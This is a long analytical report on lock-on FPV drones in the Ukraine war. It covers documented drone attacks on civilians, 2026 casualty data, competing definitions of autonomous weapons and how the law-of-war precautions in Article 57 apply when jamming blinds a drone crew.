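Some pilots may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. HRMMU saw footage from Ukrainian-held parts of the region in which people in uniform, some of them armed, used unmarked vehicles that looked civilian. Russian soldiers across the river also used civilian cars and clothing. That could explain some attacks on cars, but hardly the attacks on marked ambulances or on a man with his hands up. Posts on Russian Telegram channels described parts of Kherson as a "red zone" in which any moving vehicle was a target. A pilot who accepted that rule had no reason to check who was inside. HRMMU could not establish whether the channels represented the Russian forces, but the Commission linked them to drone units of the 18th Combined Arms Army and the "Dnepr" group of forces.

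Many of the drones in these cases gave crews a better view than an ordinary FPV drone does. The Commission found that crews mostly used modified commercial quadcopters, which can hover over a person, drop a munition and fly home. HRMMU attributes most of the casualties to FPV drones, but many of the cases it describes involve a dropped munition, so it may be using the term broadly. The Kherson evidence shows that a good picture and plenty of time did not stop these crews from attacking civilians, but it is weaker evidence of what a pilot with two seconds of grainy video would do.

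### Russia's response

Russia has not given the investigators its account of the attacks. It does not recognise the Commission, and by October 2025 it had not answered 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. Human Rights Watch sent the Russian government its findings and questions in April 2025 and followed up in May, but had received no reply when it finished its research. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) reports that both sides deny targeting civilians.

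Russian drone operators in Kherson region came closest to giving an explanation when Russian media interviewed them in February 2024. According to the Commission of Inquiry's later report, they said they observed all territories and destroyed whatever could hinder them.

Russian officials also accuse Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in occupied areas. The Commission examined these allegations but could not reach a conclusion, because it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no answers from Russia.

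### The casualty figures for 2026

Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, compared with 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025, according to Reuters. Deaths rose by 92 percent and total casualties by 65 percent. July was the worst month of the war for casualties from these drones, with at least 111 people killed and 710 injured, according to HRMMU data cited in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

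The toll from short-range drones had fallen by October, when they caused about 450 of 2,353 casualties (19 percent), according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Weather, evacuations and the number of people outdoors also affect the count, so the drop isn't evidence that pilots had become more careful.

HRMMU counts only casualties it has verified itself, as Bluewin's *UN* (2026) explains, so its figures are minimums. Its staff visit the sites of attacks, interview survivors, witnesses, doctors and local officials, and check open sources. They also add cases as evidence arrives. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), put May's deaths from all weapons at 274, and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 282.

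The count is much less complete in Russian-occupied territory, where the attacking drones would normally be Ukrainian. In *Deadly Drones*, HRMMU recorded 61 civilians killed and 282 injured there by short-range drones up to April 2025, mostly in occupied parts of Donetsk region. In the cases it reviewed, the drones hit cars and buses that showed no sign of military use. At least six attacks struck ambulances. In January 2024, a drone hit an intensive care ambulance in Horlivka and killed a paramedic.

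There seems to be no 2026 figure for civilian casualties from drones alone in occupied territory. For all weapons, HRMMU verified 25 deaths and 50 injuries there in July. In October it verified 12 deaths and 18 injuries, while Russian authorities reported at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries, according to Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026). The UN cannot check the Russian numbers, which may be inflated or include non-civilians. HRMMU (2026) verified fewer casualties in occupied areas in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but public information from those areas is also becoming scarcer, so the fall may reflect weaker evidence. The large gap between the two sides' verified casualties is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more careful Ukrainian crews are.

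None of these figures separates victims whom a pilot chose from bystanders, or shows how many of the drones were using lock-on.

### Pilots who turned away

Pilots do sometimes hold back when they see someone surrendering. In May 2023 a Ukrainian drone crew was attacking Russian trenches near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, when a soldier, Ruslan Anitin, gestured to the drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone and led him to Ukrainian lines. Their brigade published the footage, which was good publicity and might encourage other Russians to surrender.

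That drone could hover while the crew worked out what Anitin wanted and decided what to do. A diving FPV drone leaves the pilot a few seconds at most, and he can't answer the person on the ground. The case shows that a crew with a picture may spare someone, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in the last moments of an FPV attack.

Casualty figures can't show whether crews with a clear picture have spared civilians either. If a pilot recognises a farmer and flies on, nobody is hurt, the farmer may never know, and there is no strike for the UN to investigate. Units have little reason to publish footage of attacks they called off, and Ukraine's log of video-verified strikes doesn't include those attacks. Armies could measure restraint by recording abandoned attacks and the reasons for them, which would also show how much the final look achieves.

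Some survivors describe drones that left them alive, but that doesn't show that the pilots chose to spare them. A 22-year-old mechanic from Antonivka told Human Rights Watch that a drone wounded him with a grenade, hovered over him for several minutes and then left. The pilot may have decided not to attack again or may have had no second grenade. A man in Kharkiv region told HRMMU that he pretended to be dead so that the drone above him would not drop another munition.

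The evidence suggests that the final look gives a crew that wants to obey the law a chance to stop, but also helps crews that want to kill civilians aim better. People in Kherson would gain little if the pilots hunting them kept a clear picture until impact. Jamming that brings the drone down protects them more, and lock-on could take that protection away.

### What the recording proves

A pilot's video can also show what he knew. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and investigators can rarely see what an artillery crew knew when it fired. The Commission of Inquiry reviewed hundreds of videos from Kherson in which drones struck visibly civilian targets, and it treated them as proof that the attacks were deliberate. It also found that publishing footage of civilians being killed and injured was itself the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity.

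The investigators had this evidence largely because people close to the attackers chose to publish it. HRMMU said it could not review any footage from Ukrainian drones operating in occupied territory or in Russia because none was public. Ukrainian units post many clips of strikes on soldiers and vehicles, so HRMMU probably meant footage of the kinds of attacks it was investigating. Either way, the investigators could say much more about what Russian pilots saw than what Ukrainian pilots saw.

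The amount of footage available also affects what investigators can establish. On the day of the attack on the 23-year-old cyclist, a Russian channel posted a three-second clip of a still image from the drone, with a caption claiming that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles. Twelve days later, a channel posted a longer version that showed the drone following her, the munition falling and her cycling on. Human Rights Watch matched the two, and she confirmed that both showed the attack on her. The first clip alone would have given investigators only an image of a person on a bicycle and a false caption.

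Jamming can remove the end of a recording even if the crew wants to keep it. How much that matters depends on what happened earlier in the flight. On 31 October 2024 a quadcopter flew about 1.2 km along the main road in Antonivka before hitting the back of a car whose driver was on his way to visit his mother in hospital. If the picture had failed 300 metres before impact, footage of the first 900 metres would still have shown the pilot flying along a road with civilian traffic. If a pilot locks on to a marked ambulance, footage of him selecting it is already strong evidence, whatever happens afterwards.

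The last seconds of a recording matter most when someone else enters the frame. In a video from Dniprovskyi on 9 October 2024, a drone approaches two pedestrians, and a cyclist passes them just as the munition falls. A recording that stopped ten seconds earlier might not have shown the cyclist. If he had died, investigators could not have established from that shorter recording whether the pilot saw him coming, tried to stop the attack or had already lost control.

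When footage ends before impact, a pilot who saw a child and struck anyway could therefore blame jamming, while one who really lost his picture could not prove it. A published clip that ends early doesn't show whether the pilot lost his picture, because an editor could have cut it there. Even complete videos can be unclear. In many cases Human Rights Watch could not tell whether civilians were using the vehicles or houses under attack, often because the picture was poor or showed no people.

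Other records could fill part of the gap. A reconnaissance drone may have filmed the impact, and a connection log could show when each link failed and whether the pilot sent a command to turn away. Human Rights Watch recommends that all states keep comprehensive flight logs for military drones and give investigators access to them. A log could show whether the pilot could still have seen people beside the target, but not who was there.

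## When does finishing an attack become choosing a target?

When a pilot marks a truck and switches on terminal guidance, a person has chosen the target and the software only finishes the attack. If a crew instead sends a drone to a village to hit any truck it finds there, the software chooses the truck. Most official definitions would class only the second drone as an autonomous weapon. Many drones fall between these two cases, and some of them are already flying in Ukraine.

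The classification matters because the special rules that states have discussed for more than a decade would cover only autonomous weapons. In a 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, which are military however anyone uses them. If drones with lock-on counted as autonomous weapons, those rules would stop crews from locking on to a soldier, or to a van full of ammunition, which is a military objective only because of its use.

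### Four definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes both definitions from the January 2023 edition, which he still treated as current in August 2026.

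The ICRC's definition, which is close to the American one, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. Governments have been working on a third definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and booby-traps.

When CSIS studied Ukraine's forces, the country had no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy, although its 2025 drone guidelines offer one. CSIS found that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", or to describe any drone with automatic navigation or targeting. A Ukrainian announcement about "autonomous drones" may therefore describe drones that the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous.

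| | What makes a weapon autonomous | A drone locked on to a truck that the pilot marked |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 edition | It can select and engage targets by itself once activated | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | It selects and engages targets without human intervention | Probably not autonomous, unless tracking counts as selecting |
| CCW draft, June 2026 | It can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator | Not autonomous, because the attackers determined the specific target |
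| Ukraine, as CSIS found it | No formal definition | No formal answer |

All three definitions depend on the word "select", and governments don't agree on what it means. According to Sari, the ICRC explained it in 2015 as meaning to "search for or detect, identify, track" a target. Read literally, that would include a drone that only tracks. Britain used a narrower meaning in 2018, when it suggested that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, can detect targets that fit its operator's settings but doesn't select them by its own reasoning.

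Sari looks instead at how armies choose targets in practice. In NATO doctrine, selection is a series of filters. Commanders decide what kinds of target they want, analysts find candidates, and others check that an attack on each would be lawful and useful. Just before the attack, the crew has to confirm that the object in front of it is the approved target.

In an FPV strike, the reconnaissance crew, the commander and the pilot go through a shorter version of this process. They have applied all their filters by the time the pilot flips the switch. The tracker still compares possible matches in each new frame, but only to find the truck the pilot marked.

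### US policy on a drone that loses its link

US policy treats homing weapons as semi-autonomous because it separates choosing a target from the steering that follows. Since 2012 the directive has listed terminal guidance among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Sari cites the HARM, an American missile that homes in on an enemy radar's emissions. It can adjust where it hits but doesn't choose between radars.

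Some homing weapons find their target only after launch, when nobody can see what they have found. In a 2025 paper for the CCW talks, which Sari quotes, the United States argued that an operator generally fires such a weapon when he expects it to lock on to the target he intends to strike. A TFL-1 pilot has more reason to be confident, because he sees the red square around the truck before he gives up control. If those weapons count as semi-autonomous, it is hard to see why the drone would not.

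The directive's 2012 edition also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if the communications link degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The definitions in the 2023 edition lead to the same result by themselves. A drone designed to pick a new target when its link fails counts as autonomous, because it is no longer intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

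A drone that loses its link and flies on to the marked truck satisfies this rule. The rule protects people from being chosen as targets by a machine. It doesn't require anyone to keep watching or the drone to turn away when the video fails, so it doesn't protect a civilian who walks up to the truck after that. The directive binds only American forces, although companies that hope to sell to the Pentagon have a reason to design for it.

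### What states agreed in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

At the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) did not clearly exclude lock-on from its definition of autonomous weapons. A weapon could still count as autonomous if a human operator had set "the parameters of the target(s)", and someone could have argued that marking a truck only sets a parameter. The same draft restored the word "identify" alongside "select, and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for disarmament campaigners, records that the chair was trying to address concerns that restoring it would narrow the definition. The concern was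 reasonable, because a weapon would now have to do all three, and a tracker that follows a patch of pixels doesn't identify anything.

A sentence added in March 2026 removed most of the doubt about lock-on. By June, the sentence excluded any system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged". That wording clearly applies to a pilot who marks one truck.

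The harder argument was over how to refer to groups of targets. According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended the final session, the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead of "the specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate feared that an army could describe a group by its appearance, for example people in uniform carrying weapons, and claim to have determined the target. The campaigner adds that a farmer in a khaki shirt with a long tool might fit that description. The final text kept "the specific group of targets".

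The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to close this gap before the group adopted its report in September. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he recorded the understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. Under that understanding, if they name only a category and the system determines which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose.

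That differs from US policy, under which a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only selected targets. The difference matters for drones with more than one mode. An October 2026 article by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that the Bumblebee, the drone in the warehouse attack near Borysivka, can work with or without a pilot. Its capability would bring it under the Geneva definition, but the exclusion applies when people determine the specific target, so its classification could change from one flight to the next. An investigator with only the wreckage might not be able to tell whether people had determined the target.

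The September report also included a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and other states weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The words removed included "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability". Traceability would have mattered to anyone trying to reconstruct an attack whose video cut out.

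Ireland and Norway secured a sentence requiring people to work out which measures are necessary to comply with the law of war and to carry them out. OhmyNews suggests this could mean making a weapon able to stop if civilians appear. Türkiye stated for the record that it didn't read the report as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. These provisions wouldn't apply to a drone locked on to one marked truck, because it falls outside the definition.

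The next decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. By September, a majority of 70 parties had supported negotiating a binding treaty. The conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed during the last night. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, calls the outcome a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

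Nothing has changed for drone crews in Ukraine. The September definition is a working text that the new group can alter, and Russia can block whatever the group produces.

### Five harder cases

If a pilot marks a van and the tracker jumps to another van passing it, the drone hits a van that no person chose. The drone is still semi-autonomous under US policy, because its designers and pilot intended it to hit only the marked van. The directive calls the result an unintended engagement, and aims to prevent such engagements by semi-autonomous weapons too. The Geneva text probably leads to the same answer, because the pilot did determine a specific target. Otherwise, every homing missile that can follow a decoy would be an autonomous weapon.

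That is sensible if locks rarely jump. If a crew knew that a third of its locks jumped on busy roads and kept using them there, it would in effect be attacking whichever van the software locked onto. Nobody has published an error rate that would show how close any system comes to that rate.

A drone that searches again after losing its target is harder to classify. Suppose a truck driving at 50 km/h goes behind some trees, on a road that carries 300 vehicles an hour at the same speed, or about six per kilometre. After one second the truck can be at most 14 metres further on, and the chance that another vehicle is in that stretch is about 8 percent. After ten seconds the truck can be up to 139 metres further on, and the chance rises to about 57 percent. A drone that looks for the truck after one second is still tracking it, but one that looks after ten seconds may well have to choose between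 vehicles.

Software that compares vehicles with a stored image of the marked truck is meant to carry out the pilot's choice, though it may fail. If it accepts anything it recognises as a truck, it is attacking a category rather than the pilot's target. Sari describes the same shift in missiles, which start to resemble weapons such as the Israeli Harpy once operators let the seeker accept any member of a class within a search area. The Harpy circles over an area and attacks any radar whose signal matches its library. The directive also requires weapons to finish an attack within the time that the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or seek the operator's input. A drone that has lost its link can't contact the operator, so a long second search would be hard to reconcile with US policy.

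In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers parked at air bases. It later said that some of the drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to their designated targets. No outside investigation seems to have tested this claim. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at ISW, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians afterwards repainted aircraft so that drones comparing them with preloaded images might fail to recognise them. The repainting suggests that Russia took the SBU's claim seriously, but doesn't show that it was true.

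If each drone had a particular bomber as its target, the attack was homing, which the American clause on lost communications allows. If the drones carried images of a type of bomber and attacked any aircraft that matched, the software chose its targets from a category. But planners who had picked out a particular row of bombers in a satellite photograph could also say they had chosen a specific group. The danger to civilians would be much the same under any of these descriptions, because bombers at an air base are military objectives by nature and usually have few civilians near them.

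The Molniya that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna for contacting an operator, so nobody could steer or stop it after launch. That doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Some missiles fly to coordinates that people entered before launch and, as Sari points out, can't select targets at all. Investigators found object-recognition code in the drone's computer, which is better evidence that the drone chose the target. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed that it did so with AI.

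Even so, the operators had reportedly sent it to that petrol station and left only the exact object to the software. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software only chose where to strike, but if the target was a propane tank, the software chose it from a category. The drone is probably better described as autonomous, because its software had to recognise an object before it could attack, and the operators couldn't know which one it would find. If it counted as semi-autonomous, an army could call almost any weapon semi-autonomous by naming a large enough target, such as a village. The chair's understanding in Geneva seems designed to prevent this.

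The clearest case is a Russian drone that a Ukrainian specialist in electronic and radio warfare described in May 2025. ISW relayed his report that the drones flew in groups of up to six, recognised each other by wing colour and navigated by comparing the ground with stored images. They reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without needing an operator to approve the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon under every definition in the table.

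The evidence for this classification is limited. The report came from one specialist on the Ukrainian side, and Stepanenko later told Euromaidan Press that the automatic decision-making component was "still missing" on the battlefield. In August 2026, a month after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons (Burkhalter, 2026, *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*).

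### Ordinary homing or a step towards machine selection?

The case for treating lock-on as ordinary homing is strong. A person looks at one object and decides to attack it, and the software does what homing missiles have done for decades. The pilot usually decides less than a minute before impact, while the people who choose a cruise missile's target may do so hours earlier. A definition of autonomous weapons that included lock-on would probably also cover much of the missile stock of every large army. Those armies would then reject the rules, and campaigners would lose the chance to restrict weapons that select their own targets.

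Lock-on differs from older homing weapons in what it can follow. A HARM missile needs a radar signal, which hardly any civilian would give off by accident. The tracker on an FPV drone will follow a bicycle as readily as a tank, so more depends on the pilot's judgement. At two kilometres, a truck may be only a few pixels long. A pilot who approves a blob because the software has labelled it a truck has technically selected a target under every definition, but the software has done most of the identifying.

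A module that tracks a truck already has a camera, a computer and control of the drone's steering, so a maker could add target selection largely through software. ZIR System plans a drone that would choose its own targets. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability for fully autonomous weapons but were not using it widely, and that he expected more adoption within 18 months. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces want to keep people in charge of engagement decisions, though people could later move to higher-level supervision while still controlling the system.

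These arguments seem to justify controls on the change from tracking to selecting, but not a broader definition that includes every tracker. For example, an army could require a new legal review before a software update lets a drone attack a category of objects, and record the mode in which each drone flew. The 2025 Geneva draft already included a recommendation for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but only for weapons that already count as autonomous. An update that turns a tracker into a selector is the change that most needs a review, but the weapon is outside the definition until the update is installed.

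Sari argues that negotiators should focus less on whether the definition joins "identify" and "select" with "and" or "and/or", and more on how the operator and machine divide the work, since people contribute to selection even in a truly autonomous system. For a drone under jamming, part of that work is noticing changes beside the target. During the blind interval, neither the pilot nor the tracker does this, even if the pilot chose the target well.

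## What does the law of war require of an attacker who can no longer see?

No treaty deals specifically with drones that lose their link. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article lists the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. States negotiated it when most attackers were infantry, gunners or aircrew. Lawyers have to reason by analogy when a crew has marked a lawful target, lost the picture and can't turn the drone away.

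There doesn't appear to be any legal commentary from 2025 or 2026 that applies Article 57 in detail to lock-on in Ukraine. Recent legal writing on weapons that use AI, such as Sari's, is mostly about which of them count as autonomous. The most useful arguments come from older work on bombers, cruise missiles and autonomous weapons.

### The rules that bind Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1989, and Russia took over its treaties. Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own seat at the United Nations, ratified it in 1990. In 2019 Russia withdrew its advance consent to inquiries by the Protocol's fact-finding commission, but it remained a party to the Protocol.

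A state that has not joined Additional Protocol I would still have much the same duties. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, conclude that the core of Article 57 is also customary law, which binds every state. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it copied the wording of several of these rules into an air force manual in 1976, before states had adopted the Protocol.

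| Part of Article 57 | What it requires | When it matters for a drone crew |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | The whole flight |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Before lock-on |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | All feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | When choosing the drone, the place and the time |
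| 57(2)(b) | Cancelling or suspending the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Until impact, if the crew can still act |

If the target is still military, the duty to cancel requires the crew to stop only when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot who sees one cyclist beside a truck full of ammunition might judge that the harm would not be excessive and continue the attack without breaking this rule. He would probably still have to consider coming round again, because the duty to minimise civilian harm applies even when the harm would not be excessive.

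Most of these duties depend on what is "feasible". Britain, Germany, France and several other states have declared that they take this to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), a non-binding restatement by experts convened by a Harvard University programme, uses the same definition. Russia and Ukraine accepted that wording in a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, although the definition formally applies only to that protocol.

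Britain's military manual lists factors for a commander to consider, including the importance and urgency of the target, the weapons available, conditions that affect accuracy, civilians nearby and the risk to the commander's own troops. Jamming affects several of these. It limits what a crew can do at the end of the flight, but a crew that expects jamming has to take it into account beforehand. According to Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, an attacker must take the measures that a reasonable fighter would take in the same or similar circumstances, using the information reasonably available.

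Sassòli and Quintin think these duties fall on those who can take the precaution in practice and know the risks, whatever their rank. That includes the pilot who flips the lock-on switch as well as the commander who sent the drone. Switzerland once declared that it would apply the detailed precautions only to commanders of battalions and larger units, but it has since withdrawn that reservation. A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime, which generally requires intent, but Sassòli and Quintin argue that a state can be responsible for its soldiers' negligence too.

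For a crew that expects jamming, these rules could mean that its duties end when it can no longer see the target, that it must check more before locking on, or that it must justify using such a drone at all. The three readings are compatible, and each has some support.

### Does the duty to cancel end with the picture?

The words "becomes apparent" favour the crew. During the negotiations Brazil wanted "if they perceive" instead, but later accepted "apparent" on the understanding that it meant becoming aware. Sassòli and Quintin conclude that the rule covers only an attacker who actually realises, while the attack is under way, that it is unlawful. A pilot looking at static can't realise that a child has walked up to the truck, and if his commands no longer reach the drone, he couldn't do anything about it anyway.

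When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Sassòli and Quintin regard the need for practical possibility as obvious, but they reject the idea that a soldier who knows an attack is unlawful may continue it because he lacks formal authority to stop it.

Losing the picture doesn't always end the duty to call off an attack. The duty ends when the crew has no way of learning that it should stop the attack, or no way of stopping it. Video and commands travel over separate links, and the crew often has a second drone. Suppose jamming cuts only the attacking drone's video, while a reconnaissance drone still shows the navigator the target. If a school bus stops beside the target and the pilot's commands still get through, the crew has to turn the drone away. If the video survives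 and the commands fail, the crew can see the bus arrive but can't stop the attack.

If this reading is the whole law, it has the uncomfortable result that a crew can reduce its obligations by looking less. A pilot could lock on from a kilometre away, take off his goggles and never learn anything that would oblige him to stop. Sassòli and Quintin avoid this result by treating carelessness as a breach of the duty to verify the target.

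The duty of constant care also makes it hard to defend a crew that deliberately stops looking. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations. The experts who wrote the manual, including Jensen, took "constant" to require awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not only while preparing it. If the same holds for drones, a crew that can spare a reconnaissance drone should keep it over the target while the crew can still stop the attack.

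The crew doesn't seem to break the rule on cancelling an attack when it can neither see the target nor stop the attack. The remaining question is whether it should have locked on in the first place.

### What must a crew do if it expects to lose the picture?

Sassòli and Quintin argue that when the people carrying out an attack can verify less, the people planning it must verify more. They were writing about missiles and aircraft, but the argument also applies to a drone pilot who may see nothing for the last 300 metres. He and his commander have to do more of the checking before he turns on autonomous guidance.

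A similar debate followed the 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which NATO pilots flew high to avoid air defences and once bombed refugees they had mistaken for a military convoy. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that the pilots would have been more likely to avoid the mistake if they had flown lower. A.P.V. Rogers, a former head of the British army's legal service, argued that aircrew need not put themselves at risk to look more closely, but that they should not attack if failure to verify the target created a real danger to civilians and neither the aircrew nor friendly troops were in immediate danger. On that reasoning, a crew that can't get a proper look because of jamming can leave the target alone.

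Crews near the front use lock-on largely because they expect jamming, so they can hardly treat the loss of the picture as bad luck. According to Sassòli and Quintin, a failed precaution doesn't make a past attack unlawful, but it may oblige an army to change its practice. They cite the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a recurrence after an attack missed its planned targets. If a unit's drones had repeatedly switched from one van to another on busy roads, the unit would struggle to defend the next such strike as an accident.

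Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be. The ICRC's 1987 commentary tells planners to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. Markham and Schmitt consider near certainty unrealistic in combat and would let attackers weigh the remaining doubt against the military advantage once they had used every reasonable means of checking. *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024), which draws on a workshop of military lawyers and academics, holds that there is no fixed threshold and that the certainty required depends on the circumstances. The Protocol does require attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt.

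Even on the flexible view, expected jamming should raise the level of certainty a pilot needs before locking on. A pilot flying by hand with a good link can begin his approach when he is 80 percent sure that a van belongs to the enemy, because he can look again on the way down and turn away. A pilot who locks on under jamming may never get that second look, so he should be as certain at lock-on as he would need to be to strike.

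An attacker who is certain of the target can still hit someone who arrives after lock-on, so the check before lock-on also has to cover who is likely to arrive in the next few seconds.

Armies already plan around the likely presence of civilians. Britain's manual recommends attacking a bridge at night if civilians use it heavily during the day. Human Rights Watch reported that after NATO killed civilians in a midday attack on a bridge at Varvarin, in Serbia, in 1999, its pilots received orders not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. NATO could expect civilians to be on a bridge on a market day without seeing who was there at the moment of impact. A drone crew can make the same judgement about a village street from a map, a clock and an hour of reconnaissance video.

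Markham and Schmitt's interpretation of proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, would weaken this precaution. They treat harm as expected if a commander acting in good faith would conclude that it was more likely than not. On the illustrative village street with 60 passers-by an hour, the chance that someone enters the danger area during a 12-second blind interval is 18 percent. A commander could leave that person out of his calculation every time, although someone would enter the danger area in about 18 of every hundred such strikes. The duty to minimise civilian harm through the choice of weapons and tactics is a better basis for objecting to those strikes, because an 18 percent risk is a reason to take a precaution when the crew could easily reduce it.

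### Does using a drone that can't be recalled need a justification?

Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, including the choice of a drone that will keep flying after its links fail. A commander who could have used a drone that the crew can steer until impact, most obviously a fibre-optic one, needs a reason for not doing so.

The best support for this reading comes from the debate about precision-guided bombs. Under HPCR's manual, attackers have no general duty to use them, but in some situations can't meet the duty to avoid or minimise civilian harm without them. Markham and Schmitt add that states don't have to buy precise weapons, but a commander whose force has them must use them when doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

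Sassòli and Quintin apply similar reasoning to cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over an area. Coalition aircraft dropped them on military targets in residential areas of Iraq in 2003. Sassòli and Quintin found no explanation from the coalition of why other weapons would not have worked, and they consider using cluster bombs in densely populated areas a breach of this duty as long as alternatives exist. A locked-on drone is far more precise than a cluster bomb, which limits the comparison, but an army using one could reasonably be asked why other weapons would not have worked.

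Sassòli and Quintin, as well as Markham and Schmitt, write that a commander with few precise weapons can save them for when they will matter most, including attacks with a high risk to civilians. For example, a unit with five fibre-optic drones and fifty radio-controlled ones with lock-on could keep the fibre-optic drones for villages and use lock-on against positions in empty fields. Doing the opposite would probably be harder to defend.

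Cost is a more doubtful reason for not taking a precaution. Sassòli and Quintin would not consider cost once the attacker has a choice of weapons available. Yoram Dinstein, the Israeli scholar who led the drafting of HPCR's manual, has written that armies don't have to use expensive smart bombs where cheaper unguided ones will do. The disagreement matters less for small drones than for bombs, because a commander who uses a better drone, or lets the pilot abandon an attack, usually gives up a cheap aircraft.

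The strongest objection to this reading is that the ability to recall a weapon matters only if it reduces harm to civilians. Article 57 requires attackers to reduce that harm, and the most controllable weapon may not do so best. Even a pilot with a perfect link can't steer away in about the last 70 metres, and a hand-flown drone may miss and hit a house. If the alternative is a mortar, a locked-on drone is often the more careful choice, even though nobody can stop it. The commander should therefore compare the expected civilian harm from the weapons he has, and count the ability to turn away as one advantage among several.

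That comparison would often require some thought. Most of Jajcay's sorties, for example, went against targets another weapon had already hit, so his commanders seem to have had alternatives fairly often, though many would have been mortars. A commander can also use the same drone differently, such as by attacking from another direction or letting the pilot fly by hand until the jamming starts.

The crew can also use a second drone to watch the target. Sassòli and Quintin argued in 2014 that drones needn't cause serious problems for precautions as long as a human controls them, partly because they can fly over a target for hours before an attack. An FPV drone can't stay up that long, but a reconnaissance drone can watch the target for the crew.

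### Would the same rules allow missiles and artillery?

Any reading of Article 57 has to work for weapons that armies have used for decades and cannot call back after firing, such as artillery. The American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks on before launch and then guides itself, taking roughly 15 seconds to reach a tank 2 km away. A strong trench jammer might blind a drone crew for slightly less time, about 12 seconds.

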